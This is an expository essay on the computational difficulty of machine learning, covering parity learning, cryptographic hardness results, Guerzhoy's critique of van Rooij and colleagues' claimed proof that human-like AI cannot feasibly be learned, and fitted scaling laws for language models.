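These exceptions left open how well ordinary networks would learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network to find 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30. All of these networks can represent the rule, and one kind needs only a single neuron with a wave-shaped response. Each training step used from one to 1,024 new random examples. Barak and colleagues ran 25 trials per setting with up to four learning rates. In 15 network designs, at least a fifth of the trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate. Transformers also succeeded, but only with at least 16 examples per step.

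These problems were tiny. Even the largest, 4 bits out of 30, has only 27,405 possible subsets, and a program could have tried them all in well under a second. The growth in training time is more informative. The number of steps increased roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, the number of relevant bits, which is close to the best that statistical queries allow, even though nothing in the networks' design reflected the fact that only a few bits mattered. The exponent was larger on larger inputs, so the experiments don't show that training stays close to the limit.

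In most runs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits had been growing slowly all along. Random search would produce the same accuracy pattern, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck, and they never saw this in a million runs.

They explained this with a neuron that starts with equal weights on all the bits, so it effectively takes a majority vote. The majority vote has a small correlation with parities, and the correlation shrinks as the parity involves more bits. The gradient for a relevant bit depends on the correlation with a parity of k − 1 bits, while the gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on the smaller correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. The difference between the two gradients is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. For n = 50 bits,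 ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 examples for k = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for k = 10, which is far too many to be practical.

Barak and colleagues proved that an idealised network spends almost all of its training time with an error of 49% or more. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. They also found that widening a network beyond a certain point did not reduce the number of steps it needed to learn, although it would have if each extra neuron had been another independent guess.

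### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the learner sees partial results. To find the parity of eight bits, one can first find the parity of each of four pairs, then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes this as a tree with log₂ k levels, rounded up, for k bits, and trains a model to predict the result at every branching point.

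Partial results reduce the number of possibilities from about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the number of ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, to at most a few thousand for each of 31 separate problems. In each problem, the learner has to find which two earlier values were combined. A learner that has solved some of these problems also scores better than one that has solved none.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that even a simple type of network can efficiently learn any task that splits into easy steps in this way, if the training data include the steps. It also cites an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which accuracy was about 35% without intermediate calculations and above 99% with them.

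Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer. A single gradient update is enough if the model is given the correct earlier steps while learning each new one, and if it has somewhat more than n² examples. They tested this with 100,000 inputs of 64 bits. When 32 of the bits were relevant, a model trained only on final answers did no better than guessing. A model trained on the steps also failed when it had to build on its own earlier outputs, including its mistakes. The model given the correct earlier steps solved the problem, and so did one whose later steps were held back until the earlier ones had become reliable.

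The results depend on substantial help from the model's design and the training data. Kim and Suzuki's transformer has a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which positions to combine. In both successful versions, the training data contain the correct value of every step, which only someone who already knows the secret subset can provide. This supervision reduces the computation needed for training because whoever prepared the data has already done the hard part. It is useful when people have already written out the steps, as they have for school arithmetic, but not when nobody knows the rule.

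### Ciphers as rules that cannot be learned

Cryptographers construct rules that are easy to use and hard to learn. Anyone who has the secret key to a pseudorandom function can compute it quickly, but no fast program without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. A fast learner that predicted the outputs even slightly better than chance could make that distinction. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient method can learn them, whatever form its predictor takes, and more examples do not help.

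Valiant made this observation in 1984. He and Kearns later used cryptographic assumptions to show that some fairly simple families are hard to learn, including Boolean formulas and finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states). Cryptographers have also based several schemes on the presumed difficulty of learning noisy parity.

Fortnow (2026) mentions a partial result in the other direction in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2023 that without cryptography, certain probability distributions could be learned well. Impagliazzo's Pessiland, a hypothetical world with hard problems but no cryptography, would have at least this benefit. According to Fortnow, the result applies only to data from processes with a relatively small starting state.

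All these hardness results assume more than P ≠ NP. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Barak and David Xiao showed that standard kinds of reduction cannot prove improper learning hard from NP-hardness alone, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. Blanc and colleagues avoided this barrier in 2025 by limiting the number of examples the learner sees as well as its running time.

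In one constructed family of rules, each rule hides a satisfiability formula with n variables. A useful example reveals the formula and one bit of an encoded solution to it. A learner with unlimited time needs only one useful example, because it can solve the formula by brute force. A learner with on the order of n examples can read most of the solution from the data without solving the formula. But with only about log n examples, no polynomial-time learner succeeds unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

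Blanc and colleagues also prove a sharper version, in which learning takes exponential time if the number of examples is too small by a constant factor. That version assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, which would be false if the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 hold up. The version with log n examples would be unaffected. The family is artificial, but it shows that data can replace computation when the data reflects hard work that somebody has already done, as biologists had for AlphaFold.

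Fortnow shows that when an efficient model cannot learn a pattern, its best option can be to treat the data as random. Suppose a generator expands a secret 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits that look random. Someone who knew the generator could describe the output in 128 bits. Fortnow proves that any efficient model that does at least as well as treating every bit as a fair coin flip must itself be almost the same as coin flips, so it needs about 1,000 bits to describe the output. He suggests that machine learning handles complex data similarly, by assigning probabilities to what it cannot compute. For example, a language model can still predict the rest of a page that contains an encrypted message.

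Fortnow also gives an example in which training a system takes far more computation than running it. The data are pairs of an encrypted message and the original, all with the same key. A model that had the key among its weights could decrypt each message quickly, but training a model to find the key would amount to breaking the cipher, which no efficient training method is likely to do.

### How much of real learning resembles parity

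Barak and colleagues left open whether tasks such as understanding language or writing programs contain parts that resemble parity, and nobody has a good way to measure this. But parity has some unusual features, and a task that lacks them may be much easier to learn.

Most importantly, partial knowledge of a parity function doesn't help predict its output. On random inputs, knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no advantage over guessing. By contrast, someone who can recognise whiskers but not paws will still identify cats better than chance, and training can build on that.

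This depends on the inputs being uniformly random, which real data seldom are. If each of 50 bits is 1 only 10% of the time and the secret subset has ten bits, the label is 1 about 57% of the time when a given relevant bit is 1, and about 43% of the time when it is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the two percentages are equal. With around 10,000 examples, a learner could find the ten bits by counting, without searching through 10 billion subsets. The same imbalance gives gradient descent a signal it can use, and several studies cited by Barak and colleagues prove that neural networks can learn parities efficiently on suitably uneven data.

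Parity also stops being hard when the learner can choose its own inputs. It can set a single bit to 1 and all the others to 0, and the label then shows whether that bit is in the subset. Fifty such experiments reveal the whole subset. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, repeating each experiment 15 times and taking the majority label gives the right subset more than 99% of the time. Servedio describes similar gains for other families of rules, including those that depend on only a few of many inputs. An AI system that can run programs or laboratory tests therefore has options that a system trained on a fixed collection of text lacks. Experiments do not help against a well-designed cipher, because cryptographers require it to remain secure even when the attacker chooses the inputs.

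Some useful tasks look more like parity. The result of a long calculation can depend on every step, so if one step is wrong, the final answer doesn't show which steps were right. Debugging a program can be similar when two errors have to be fixed before any test passes. People usually deal with such tasks by checking intermediate results, and much training text contains worked solutions. These tasks should be hardest to learn in fields where nobody has written down the steps and experiments are slow or impossible.

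The hardness theorems show that no efficient method learns everything, but they do not establish whether most human skills are among the hard cases. Children learn languages from limited data, which suggests that languages are not hard to learn in the way ciphers are, at least for learners with the human brain's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same data. Some researchers claim to have proved that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data, but such a proof would have to show that human behaviour itself contains the hard cases.

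## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

The claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their main concern is understanding the human mind. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers used "AI" to mean using computers to develop theories of how people think, and van Rooij and colleagues want to revive that practice. They accept computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, but reject what they call makeism, the belief that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it would be enough to explain it.

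Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that building a human-like mind is infeasible, even if such a mind is computable in principle. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be a "decoy" that seems human-like but isn't.

### An engineer under ideal conditions

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning and works under unusually good conditions:

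- Dr Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour that contain no errors or bias.
- Every learning method is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves as required exists, because human cognition is itself a computation.
- The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and the learning method may fail most of the time.

Engineers in practice work with text scraped from the internet and have none of these advantages. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible for Dr Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They therefore call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

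They name the task AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia receives a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D. The task is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation drawn at random from D. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits | n = 100 |
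| B | All possible behaviours, each written as a string of m bits | m = 10, which gives 1,024 behaviours |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that people might show in situation s | 64 of the 1,024 |
| D | The distribution of pairs of a situation and a behaviour | Pairs observed in people |
| K | The maximum length of the program | The memory Dr Ingenia has |
| ε(n) | The required margin over chance | 1/n, or one percentage point |
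| δ(n) | The required probability that learning succeeds | 1/n, or 1% |

In this example, a behaviour picked at random is human-like 64/1,024 = 6.25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to reach 7.25%, and the learning method has to produce such a program only once in 100 attempts. Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues also allow that every candidate program may run in polynomial time. The difficulty they claim to have found is therefore in training a program, not in running it.

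### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

To prove that AI-by-Learning is hard, van Rooij and colleagues translate a known hard problem into it. In this problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, the examples are pairs of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. One of two cases is certain to hold:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, fast or slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

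The task is to find out which case holds. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can do this unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, even though the two cases are far apart. For c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the best program in the chance case beats guessing by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, compared with perfect prediction in the other case. Roughly speaking, Hirahara encrypts the labels so that only a program containing certain random tables can recover them. A short program has room for only a few tables, and it is NP-hard to decide whether a few are enough.

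Suppose someone had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. That person could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. There are then two possible behaviours, and chance is 50%. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times. If each run succeeds with probability 1%, about 460 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success.
3. Test the program from each run on fresh examples. A million examples are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%.
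4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so the method almost certainly finds one that beats chance. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length has a noticeable advantage, so none passes the test. The procedure takes polynomial time, which contradicts the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this the Ingenia theorem.

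They conclude from it that because engineers built today's AI systems in a reasonable amount of time, these systems cannot be solutions to an intractable problem and must be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They infer that if a system seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough. They also argue that engineers could not model language, reasoning and perception separately and then combine the models, because an efficient way of doing so would be an efficient way of modelling the whole mind.

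### Two meanings of D

The reduction works only if the learning method succeeds on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and nobody has shown that those examples resemble anything people do. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified this as the central flaw. Computational Brain & Behavior, which had published the original paper, published his reply in 2026.

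Guerzhoy points out that D stands for two different things. In the informal description of the task, it is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples, and the appendix assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's encrypted labels. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem.

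Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have a hierarchical structure. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij has treated it as significant that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. He replies that this restriction is much too weak, because it allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce.

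The claim to have found a lower bound fails for the same reason. Clean data and modest goals make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder. Because her task is harder in this respect, its difficulty is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

### Applying the proof to ImageNet

Guerzhoy tests the proof on a task that computers have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the usual task is to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. In the proof's terms, the photographs are situations and the categories are behaviours. Each photograph has one correct category, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time.

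The rest of the argument stays the same, because the proof uses no facts about human beings. The proof would therefore imply that no efficient method can learn to classify these photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that chose the right category about 60% of the time.

Guerzhoy's other example avoids a possible objection, that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with input size while ImageNet contains photographs of limited size. The task is to decide whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this for pictures of any size by adding up the brightness of the pixels, and the rule is easy to learn from examples. Yet the same proof would imply that this task is intractable too. So either the formal problem does not capture what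 it means for a particular task to be intractable, or the proof is wrong.

The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set for Dr Ingenia makes their claim even less plausible. Suppose the behaviours are all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters that can be made from 26 letters and the space. Even if a billion billion of them were suitable replies to a given message, a random string would be suitable only about once in 40 billion tries. A language model that gave a suitable reply once in 100 tries would do about 400 million times better than chance, and current models do far better than that. Success at one size cannot refute a theorem about how the required computation grows with size. But van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to existing systems, which they say fail to meet even this standard.

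### What the theorem does establish

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives a narrower form of the theorem. Under standard assumptions, there are rules that language models and similar systems cannot learn, even though a fast program can generate examples of them. Learning theorists have known this in general terms since Valiant's work in 1984.

More precisely, each efficient learning method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may differ from method to method. If a suitable program exists for a particular distribution, a method that ignores the data and prints that program succeeds immediately. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia use any method and grant that a suitable program for human behaviour exists, so their assumptions allow this trick. In reality nobody knows what the program is, but the theorem does not measure how much research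 it would take to find a method that suits human behaviour.

The length limit K restricts the result further. In the chance case, a longer program might still predict well, because it could store more of the random tables. The reduction therefore works only for methods whose programs are no longer than the shortest perfect program, or only slightly longer. Engineers can use a larger network than the smallest one that would work. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr Ingenia can buy more memory, but this only raises K, and the hard cases are then distributions whose shortest programs are longer.

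They also write that handling complex situations would take an astronomical amount of both samples and time. The theorem does not establish the claim about samples. If some program of at most a million bits predicts perfectly, then by the standard formula for PAC learning, a learner with unlimited time would need only about 69 million samples to reach 99% accuracy with 99% confidence.

### What a repaired proof would need

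Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved whether human behaviour is easy or intractable to learn, and that a proof of intractability would face serious obstacles. He does not claim that it is easy.

One problem is that nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour. A reduction has to turn every instance of a known hard problem into a learning task. For the theorem to apply to people, each task must consist of things people would really do in the situations described. Checking this requires a definition of "human-like" precise enough to use in a proof, and the informal phrase "the distribution of human behaviour" does not provide one.

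A second obstacle is inductive bias. *Neerlandistiek (2024)*, a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on an event where van Rooij presented the theorem more carefully. According to the report, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorem helps to explain.

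A yes-or-no rule on three bits labels each of eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. After a learner has seen the correct labels for five inputs, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the remaining three. For any unseen input, four of these rules give "yes" and four give "no", so every prediction is right exactly half the time when averaged over the eight rules. A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the likely ones.

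Convolutional networks, which Krizhevsky and his colleagues used for ImageNet, have such a bias. They apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat's ear looks like in each corner. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 200 × 200 picture to every position in a layer of the same size would take 1.6 billion. This restriction suits photographs, but it would be a handicap on pictures of random dots.

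Guerzhoy acknowledges that ignoring inductive bias is not itself an error in the original proof. But a repaired proof would have to show that no inductive bias makes human behaviour feasible to learn. He grants that people may never find such a bias, or that none may exist, but to his knowledge nobody has proved this.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes produced human minds, and producing such minds is computationally intractable when P differs from NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument has a gap too, because exponential growth in the difficulty of a general problem does not determine how unlikely a single outcome of a fixed size was. Evolution also didn't have to imitate an existing creature, whereas Dr Ingenia does. Still, evolution is evidence that a blind search can produce human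 minds, given billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as the complicated algorithms, including encryption, that people can carry out with pen and paper. The data would then contain only the inputs and outputs of these calculations. Guerzhoy sees several problems with this. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and including those steps in the data may make the task much easier to learn, as with parity. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, the task may be impossible to learn, but it is no longer a natural one. People may also use only algorithms whose code is already in the training data, or close variants of them. A repaired proof would need to explain why the hard part matters in its own right.

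Even if an important part of the problem were hard, that would not prove the Ingenia theorem as van Rooij and colleagues state it, because their standard is an average over all situations. If 1% of situations involved encryption, a program could do no better than chance on those and still beat chance overall by doing well on the other 99%.

### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij, Guest and their co-authors do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy in print. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats the theorem without discussing his objection. It states that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die out before anyone creates such a system by machine learning. Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it could not support a timescale, because it describes growth for large n and gives neither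 a constant factor nor the size at which human situations would become too complex.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue that machine learning cannot automate cognitive science, because producing theories of the mind is intractable. They cite 2021 work by Patricia Rich with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, which analysed the problem of inferring a system's possible cognitive processes from its behaviour. But such a limit would apply equally to human scientists. Van Rooij and Guest accept this and conclude that good science has to be slow.

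Some of the paper's other arguments don't depend on the theorem. One is that a system that predicts human behaviour may explain nothing about how the mind works, just as people could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity. This is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of cognition, but it has no bearing on how capable the model can become or what it costs to train.

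In the article, Van Rooij and Guest also expect diminishing returns from training, because the time and data required grow prohibitively fast as situations become more complex. This claim can be tested with measurements. Engineers have measured how language models improve with more training computation and data, but mostly by how well the models predict text, not by how closely they resemble people.

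## Neural scaling laws and the measured price of better models

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of training computation. The usual measure of error is the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

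### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was in short supply, the loss L followed a power law in that resource:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters
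- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D tokens of data
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for C petaflop-days of training computation, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Doubling the computation multiplies it by about 0.97.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data.

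Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of data, although the two took about the same amount of computation. Their formula is

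L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 estimates the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from having a finite model and finite data.

Researchers have since revised both results. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found another cause. Kaplan and colleagues used mostly small models and didn't count the parameters that encode tokens, which make up a large share of a small model. The paper simulated data from Chinchilla's formula, made the same two choices, and recovered roughly Kaplan's rule for model size.

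The 2022 formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula even recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected version is

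L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

which does recommend about 20.

Researchers still dispute the form of the equation. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) found that Chinchilla's form predicts the loss of larger models better than Kaplan's. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's form predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in computation, even on Hoffmann's own data. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two forms. On one data set, the combined form's error was about a third of Chinchilla's for models larger than those used for fitting. Predictions across much larger gaps in computation have sometimes worked. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

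### A million times or ninety times

Under Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. Hoffmann's formula gives a very different price. If a developer always divides the budget in the best way, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, as C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ/(α + β)

and α and β are the exponents for size and data. With 0.34 and 0.28, γ is 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much computation.

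Later work gives other values for γ. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that it is one sixth. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fitted a value of 0.110 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

| Source | What is halved | Exponent for computation | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
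| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.178 | about 49 times |
| Liu and Gore | Reducible loss | 0.167 | 64 times |
| *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* | Reducible loss | 0.110 | about 560 times |

Most of the gap between a million and 90 comes from whether the total loss is halved or only its reducible part. Under the corrected formula, a well-balanced model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a total loss of about 2.55, of which 0.74 is reducible. One percent more computation lowers the reducible part by 0.18% but the total by only 0.05%, the same rate as in Kaplan's formula. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different texts and tokens, but it shows that both exponents can describe the same models.

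They differ on larger ones. Chinchilla's loss on the corrected formula is about 1.97, and half of that is 0.99, far below the floor of 1.82. If there is such a floor, no amount of computation will halve Chinchilla's total loss, and the million-fold figure does not apply. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves warned that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

Estimates of the compute needed to halve the reducible loss also have a weakness, because nobody can measure the loss floor directly. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate of the floor a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16. A slightly different floor would therefore noticeably change the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

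### Polynomial or exponential

Under the corrected formula, the computation needed to reach a reducible loss of ε grows as (1/ε)^5.6, which is polynomial in 1/ε but steep.

Suppose we instead measure accuracy by the number of correct decimal digits, k, so that ε = 10⁻ᵏ. Each model still requires the same computation, but as a function of k it becomes 10^(5.6k), which is exponential. Each further digit multiplies the computation by about 400,000.

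It isn't obvious whether 1/ε or the number of correct digits is the right parameter. Pollsters usually use 1/ε. Halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many interviews, and polling isn't generally considered exponentially hard. People who compute the square root of 2 count digits, because good methods need only a few more steps for each additional digit. By that standard, training a language model is extremely inefficient.

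A complexity class would also require a lower bound, but a fitted curve only describes the methods people have tried. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that beat power-law scaling, in theory and in practice, by carefully selecting the training data.

### Where the exponents might come from

If the exponents reflect a permanent property of language, better methods might only change the constant factors. If they depend on the network or the training method, research could reduce the resources needed for each further improvement.

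One theory derives scaling laws from the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Suppose a learner estimates a smooth function on a d-dimensional space by drawing straight lines between the examples it has seen. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. The error of a straight-line estimate falls with the square of that distance, so the squared error falls with its fourth power. With D examples, squared error therefore falls as D^(−4/d), which is slower when the dimension is higher. Cagnetta and colleagues credit Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, among others, with relating test error to dimension in this way.

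The theory explains why a power law appears at all, and it has support in simplified tasks, but it is harder to test on language models. If we apply the same 4/d rule to model size, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. Both teams trained on ordinary text, so a dimension inferred from the exponent is weak evidence for the theory. A better test would measure the dimension separately. The more general idea that data alone set the exponent is also hard to reconcile with shallow networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues expect them to learn language-like data much more slowly than deep ones.

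Another theory supposes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, called quanta, and that a few are needed constantly while most are rarely needed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives the scaling laws from this picture:

1. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that skill number k has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)).
2. A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors on all the others. Their combined frequency is proportional to n^(−α).
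3. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).
4. If the model has to see each skill a fixed number of times, n grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), because the next skill is always rarer than the last. The loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 0.34, a model has to learn nearly eight times as many skills to halve its reducible loss. The theory could also explain why overall progress is gradual even though networks often learn a single parity function abruptly. A model that learns thousands of skills at different times would improve smoothly on average. Researchers have proved versions of the theory for simple networks and for a mixture of many small parity tasks, according to Cagnetta and colleagues.

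Step 4 predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size. Hoffmann's original exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, fit this fairly well, since the theory predicts 0.25 for data. But the corrected exponents are 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, and data also has the larger exponent in Kaplan's formulas. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, though a model might need fewer examples of a new skill once it has learned related ones.

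Cagnetta and colleagues offer a theory with no adjustable parameters, based on two measured properties of a text collection. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^(−g). A learner trained on D tokens cannot detect correlations smaller than about 1/√D, so it can use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)). Its excess loss should therefore fall as D^(−g/(2b)).

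For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by AI models, the measured values g = 0.325 and b = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The losses of small transformers agreed with both predictions within the margin of error. This theory is the most convincing of the data-based ones because its predictions came from separate measurements. However, the models tested could use only a few dozen tokens of context, while current models can use hundreds of thousands.

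Liu and Gore reject the idea that the exponents come mainly from the data. They attribute them to how transformers work:

- The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities makes learning slow down as predictions become confident, so part of the loss falls with the cube root of training time.
- A network packs more features into its lists of numbers than there is room for, and the resulting interference falls in proportion to the length of the lists.
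- Layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so another part of the loss falls in proportion to their number.

With the best network shape and division of the budget, these effects combine into an exponent of one sixth for computation. When the exponent for training time was not fixed in advance, fits to four models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted third. The evidence for the effects of width and depth is weaker. Liu and Gore suggest that the data might determine the exponents early in training, while the network's own mechanics might determine them later.

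They think changes to data or design mostly affect the coefficients. They cite Muon, a newer training algorithm, which seems to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. Their claim covers one family of networks, and they hope there are others with better exponents. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) called the cause of the power law unclear, and the theories published since have not settled the question.

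### Whether loss tracks ability

People buy language models for their performance on tasks, which usually improves as loss falls. For example, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's by the corrected formula, but its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher's.

Results varied a lot by subject. Chinchilla beat Gopher by eight points in high-school mathematics and lost to it by five in college mathematics. Scores in both subjects were close to the 25% that guessing would give, so chance may explain some of the variation. But average performance over all text can't determine how good a model is at each task people use it for.

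A model can learn a new skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on carrying a digit correctly in addition. If training raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 5% to 90%, the loss on them drops from 3.0 to 0.1. The average loss, however, drops by less than 0.003, which a developer watching only the average would hardly notice.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the type of feedback a task provides determines whether more scale will help. Code is good training material because its errors are often local and a computer can check it, while a single reward at the end of a long task reveals little about what went wrong. The argument is consistent with the results on parity, which is much easier to learn when intermediate steps are provided. Zhao ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback but does not measure how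 the resources needed to learn them grow.

### Intelligence as a logarithm

Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Kaplan's formula to work out how much computation greater accuracy requires. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of computation, and the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The paradox is that people find the resulting models far more useful despite these poor returns.

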